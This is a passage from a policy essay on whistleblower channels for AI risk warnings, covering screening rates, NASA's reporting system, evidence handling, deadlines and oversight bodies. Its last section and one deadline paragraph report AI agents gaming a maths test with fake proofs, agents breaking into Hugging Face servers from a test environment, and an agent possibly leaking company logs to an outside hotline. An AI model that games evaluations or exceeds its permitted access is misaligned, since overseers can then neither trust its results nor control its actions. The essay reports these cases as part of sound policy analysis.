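Suppose a channel receives 1,500 reports in a year and 30 of them describe serious dangers. An expert spends an hour screening each report. She catches 80% of the serious ones and wrongly passes on 10% of the rest, so she passes on 24 real warnings and 147 false alarms. Only 14% of the reports she passes on are real warnings, even though she judges about 90% of all reports correctly.

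A screener who doesn't know the subject would do much worse. If he caught half of the serious reports and wrongly passed 30% of the others, he would send on 15 real warnings and 441 false alarms, so only about 3% of the reports he sent on would be serious.

A second expert could then spend two days on each report that the first one passed. If the second expert is just as accurate and makes independent mistakes, the figures are:

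| Stage | Serious warnings left | False alarms left | Share that are serious | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 30 | 1,470 | 2% | None |
| After the first screen | 24 | 147 | 14% | 188 days |
| After the second review | 19 | 15 | 57% | 342 more days |

The second review removes nine in ten false alarms but also about five more real warnings, so the channel now misses 11 of the 30. Both stages together take about 530 days, or the work of two or three full-time experts.

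The second review is worth doing if the channel might delay a product, because 147 false alarms would be far too many. If the channel only asks the company a question, it can ask about all 171 reports, and a second review would mainly discard good warnings.

The table also assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes, which is optimistic. Experts trained in the same field may fall for the same false alarms. If the second reviewer passed 40% of the false alarms that got past the first, instead of 10%, about 59 would remain and only a quarter of the final reports would be real. A second reviewer from a different background could therefore help more than a slightly better one.

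The first expert also rejected 1,329 reports, including six serious ones. Screening all of them again and giving the second review to those that passed would take about 440 more days and find about four more real warnings. That is about 115 days for each warning, compared with 28 the first time.

Letting people appeal would take much less work. If all six people with serious warnings appealed and 10% of the others did, an expert would have to reread only 138 reports. To appeal, though, an anonymous whistleblower needs an inbox where she can learn that the expert rejected her report and explain what the expert missed.

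NASA's system shows that a small expert staff can screen every report but may not be able to process them all fully. When Linda Connell ran the system, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. Full processing included contacting the person who filed the report and adding a summary to the public database. Connell said that the number of reports was reaching record highs while funding had been flat since 1997.

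Aviation can tolerate this better than most fields. If NASA sets aside one pilot's report of a confusing chart, another pilot will probably send a similar one. But the engineer's warning about the valve may be the only one anybody sends.

AI regulators would also find it harder to hire experts. Ziosi notes that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and argues that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. Former employees would be obvious candidates, but they may own shares in the companies or know the people they are judging.

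### An answer instead of a verdict

A fraud investigation usually ends with a finding that someone did or did not break the rules, but a technical dispute may involve no wrongdoing. An engineer and her colleagues might all be honest and competent and still disagree about whether a valve is safe.

She needs an answer with reasons, like the letters the NRC sends. A good one might confirm that the third run was 40 degrees too cold, explain why two of the three reviewers think the valve would have passed anyway, and describe the test that could settle the matter. She would learn almost nothing from the single word "substantiated", and the FAA's reported finding on Sam Salehpour's concerns at Boeing has the same problem.

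A company could write a thoughtful reply and then carry on as before. One way to make this harder is to ask both sides what they expect to happen. For example, the evaluator who thinks poor settings made an AI model seem less able to help with biological weapons could agree with the company, before a new test, on better settings and on the minimum score that would change the release plan. After the test, neither could easily claim to have expected the result all along.

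This won't work for every dispute. Boeing and Salehpour disagreed partly about how the 787's joints would age over decades, and no test could settle that before the next aircraft left the factory. In such cases, the people running the channel can at least record the disagreement and decide when to review it.

Some reports contain both a technical disagreement and an accusation, for example that a test was too cold and that a manager hid the temperature readings. It would be best to handle the two separately, because colleagues will talk more freely about temperatures if they don't think they are witnesses in a misconduct case. NASA lists "non-punitive" among the four principles behind its system, along with voluntary, confidential and independent. But a channel that never punished anyone would be a poor place to report a manager for hiding test results, so the accusation should go to an ordinary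 investigator.

### Evidence that is secret or dangerous

A clerk who reports fraud can attach a copy of the invoice without much risk. But an AI researcher's best evidence may be the design of an unreleased model, which is worth a lot of money to a competitor, or instructions that got the model to help with a weapon.

US law partly solves the problem of commercial secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person from liability under trade secret law if she gives a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects her if she includes the secret in a court filing under seal.

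That condition excludes many technical warnings. If the researcher thinks the test was bad but legal, she isn't reporting a suspected violation, and the immunity may not cover her. The immunity also doesn't cover sending the secret directly to a journalist or a private evaluator such as METR. Congress could fix the first problem by making the reporting of serious dangers to public safety a permitted purpose. Until then, she should talk to a lawyer before sending any documents. AIWI, which helps people inside AI companies find free legal advice, recommends doing this before contacting the EU's channel too.

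The immunity also does nothing about dangerous information, which can do harm even if everyone who receives it has a legal right to see it. A channel can reduce this risk by asking for the evidence in stages:

1. The researcher names the model, the kind of danger and the planned release date, but leaves out the method.
2. An expert with permission to see sensitive material asks her questions over an encrypted connection. She explains where the company keeps the records instead of copying them.
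3. The expert inspects the records on the company's own computers and takes no copies.
4. After the company has fixed the problem, the channel publishes a short account without the dangerous details.

The company might alter the records before the expert arrives. To guard against this, the researcher can run the original file through a standard program that turns it into a short code called a hash, and send only the hash. Nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash, and changing a single character in the file would change the hash completely. If the company later produces a file that doesn't match the hash, the expert knows that someone has changed it.

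A hash of the file is useful but far from perfect. A change to the file might be innocent, and if the company deletes the file, the hash does not reveal what was in it. Opening the file to calculate the hash could also leave an entry in the access log that helps identify the whistleblower.

The third stage works only if the recipient can demand to see the records, and a company has an easy excuse to refuse. Microsoft's framework promises to publish information about its models' risks while seeking to "minimize information hazards" and protect commercially sensitive information, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Those limits are sensible for public disclosures, but if companies could also apply them to an expert reviewer, they could withhold whatever embarrassed them. Someone outside the company should decide what is too dangerous for the reviewer to see.

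The recipient also becomes a target for thieves. A channel that collected detailed evidence about several companies' most dangerous models might create a bigger risk than some of the problems people reported to it, which is the best argument for leaving the evidence where it is.

### Deadlines that fit the release date

A warning about an AI model is most useful before the company releases the model, so a channel for technical risk needs a faster response than a fraud line, where an investigation can take years and still recover the money.

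Most existing channels are too slow to deal with a risk before a model is released. The median hotline case takes 28 days, so at least half of the cases opened three weeks before a release would close too late. The NRC's review board can take 30 days to decide who should look at a concern, and its retaliation investigations can last up to a year. California requires large AI developers to show employees' reports to their directors once a quarter, so the model could have been in use for two months before the directors see a report.

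A faster schedule is possible. If three weeks remain, one expert could screen the warning by day three, as NASA's part-time staff used to, and a second could finish a review by day eight. The company could have until day 14 to reply, leaving a week to repeat the test. The NRC now aims to resolve even formal dissents from its own staff in 11 to 21 business days.

The harder problem is what to do if the deadline passes without an answer. An automatic delay would give every employee a veto. With the numbers above, a company that paused for every report that passed the first screen would pause 147 times without justification. If it paused only for reports that also passed the second review, it would pause about 34 times, and more than half of those pauses would be justified. That policy is much easier to defend, though still expensive if each pause lasts two weeks.

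A milder rule would let the company go ahead if a named executive first signed a statement listing the open warnings and explaining why they didn't justify waiting. The executive might still make the wrong decision, but couldn't later claim not to have known about the warnings. The rule would also give the company a reason to answer warnings quickly, since few executives would want to sign such a statement.

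The deadline should come before whichever step is hardest to reverse, which isn't always release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers from a test environment, so a warning about them would have been most useful before the test. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it after release, so a late warning still has some value. But if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back.

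### Employer, regulator or independent body?

The employer has the test records and can fix the problem the same day, but the managers who judge the warning may also want to release the product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions the company's board as one possible recipient. Reporting to the board bypasses those managers, but the directors also have a financial interest in the release, and most of them can't judge a technical test without asking the same managers.

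Having the government build the AI wouldn't remove this conflict, because the government would then be both employer and regulator. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests internal dissent channels for such a project, but notes that the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' whistleblower complaints, calls legal protection for people who use such channels "untested". The paper supports a proposal by the watchdog group POGO for Congress to cover these channels explicitly.

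A regulator can demand records and order changes, but it may not understand what it receives. Even the NRC, which has its own engineers, relies on plant operators for much of its information. An AI regulator would have to keep up with a technology that changes much faster than reactors do, while paying less than the companies it oversees.

The EU's AI Office is the closest thing AI has to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office's channel is open to people with a professional connection to AI providers, including contractors, shareholders and members of management. Blueprint for Free Speech says the office will redirect reports about less powerful systems to national agencies and start investigations when a company appears to have breached the AI Act. So the office can receive a warning about a danger that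 breaks no law, but it might not investigate.

People also fear regulators, which is why the FAA had NASA run its reporting system, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. That fear matters most for an engineer who signed off a test before realising it had been run at too low a temperature.

An independent body can offer both expertise and trust, but it can't make anyone act. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, and each one depended on someone else to fix the problem. That arrangement works better for a misprinted chart than for a dispute like the one over the 787. Private evaluators such as METR are weaker still, because they see only what the AI companies agree to show them, and a company that dislikes their questions can stop cooperating.

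It would probably be best to split the job between an independent body and a regulator. The independent body would receive the warning, keep the whistleblower's name confidential and have experts assess the risk. It would then ask the company to respond by a deadline, unless asking would expose her. If the company missed the deadline or answered poorly, the body would pass the case to the regulator, which would have the power to demand records and delay a release. The regulator would need only enough experts to check a few well-prepared cases a year, instead of 1,500 raw reports.

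A shared body would also help contractors and outside evaluators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that protecting them may require companies to set up additional reporting channels. Companies could instead share one independent channel.

The arrangement has drawbacks. More people would handle each report, so leaks would be more likely. The independent body would also need funding that neither the companies nor an unfriendly government could easily take away, and NASA's long period of flat funding suggests that this is difficult even for a popular programme. The arrangement also depends on a regulator with real power, which AI companies in the United States do not yet have.

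### When the whistleblower is an AI system

In September 2026, two hotlines began accepting reports from AI agents about suspected misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). One of them also takes reports from people, and lets senders choose whether to make their reports public (Сизов, 2026, *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного*).

Сизов describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which researchers gave 100 agents a series of mathematics problems. One agent found a loophole, cheating spread through the group, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" 34 extremely hard problems. But about a quarter of the agents worked against the cheating by checking the fake proofs, warning other agents and complaining to the organisers. When their complaints got no response, they sent them through a tool meant for reporting software faults.

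AI agents can notice things in material that no person has time to read, and they have no salary to lose. Their reports might also come with complete logs, which would make the reports easier to check than most people's.

Reports from AI agents could overwhelm the experts who review them. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, has received unsolicited emails from AI agents about their security concerns, which he calls "vaguely coherent" (Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). One sender described itself as an agent with $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. If a channel paid for warnings, people could use agents like that one to send thousands of them.

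Suppose AI agents increased the number of reports from 1,500 to 15,000 without adding any serious ones. The same expert screen would pass 24 real warnings and about 1,500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the reports that passed would be real. Agents would presumably add some serious warnings too, but a channel should probably keep their reports in a separate queue until it knows how many are serious. Other AI systems could screen that queue first, and experts could check a sample of the reports they reject.

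An agent's report can also create a problem for the people who run the agent. If an agent sends its company's test logs to an outside hotline, the same message may report a danger and leak a trade secret. The company might well blame the engineer who gave the agent internet access, and she would have made no report of her own for the law to protect.
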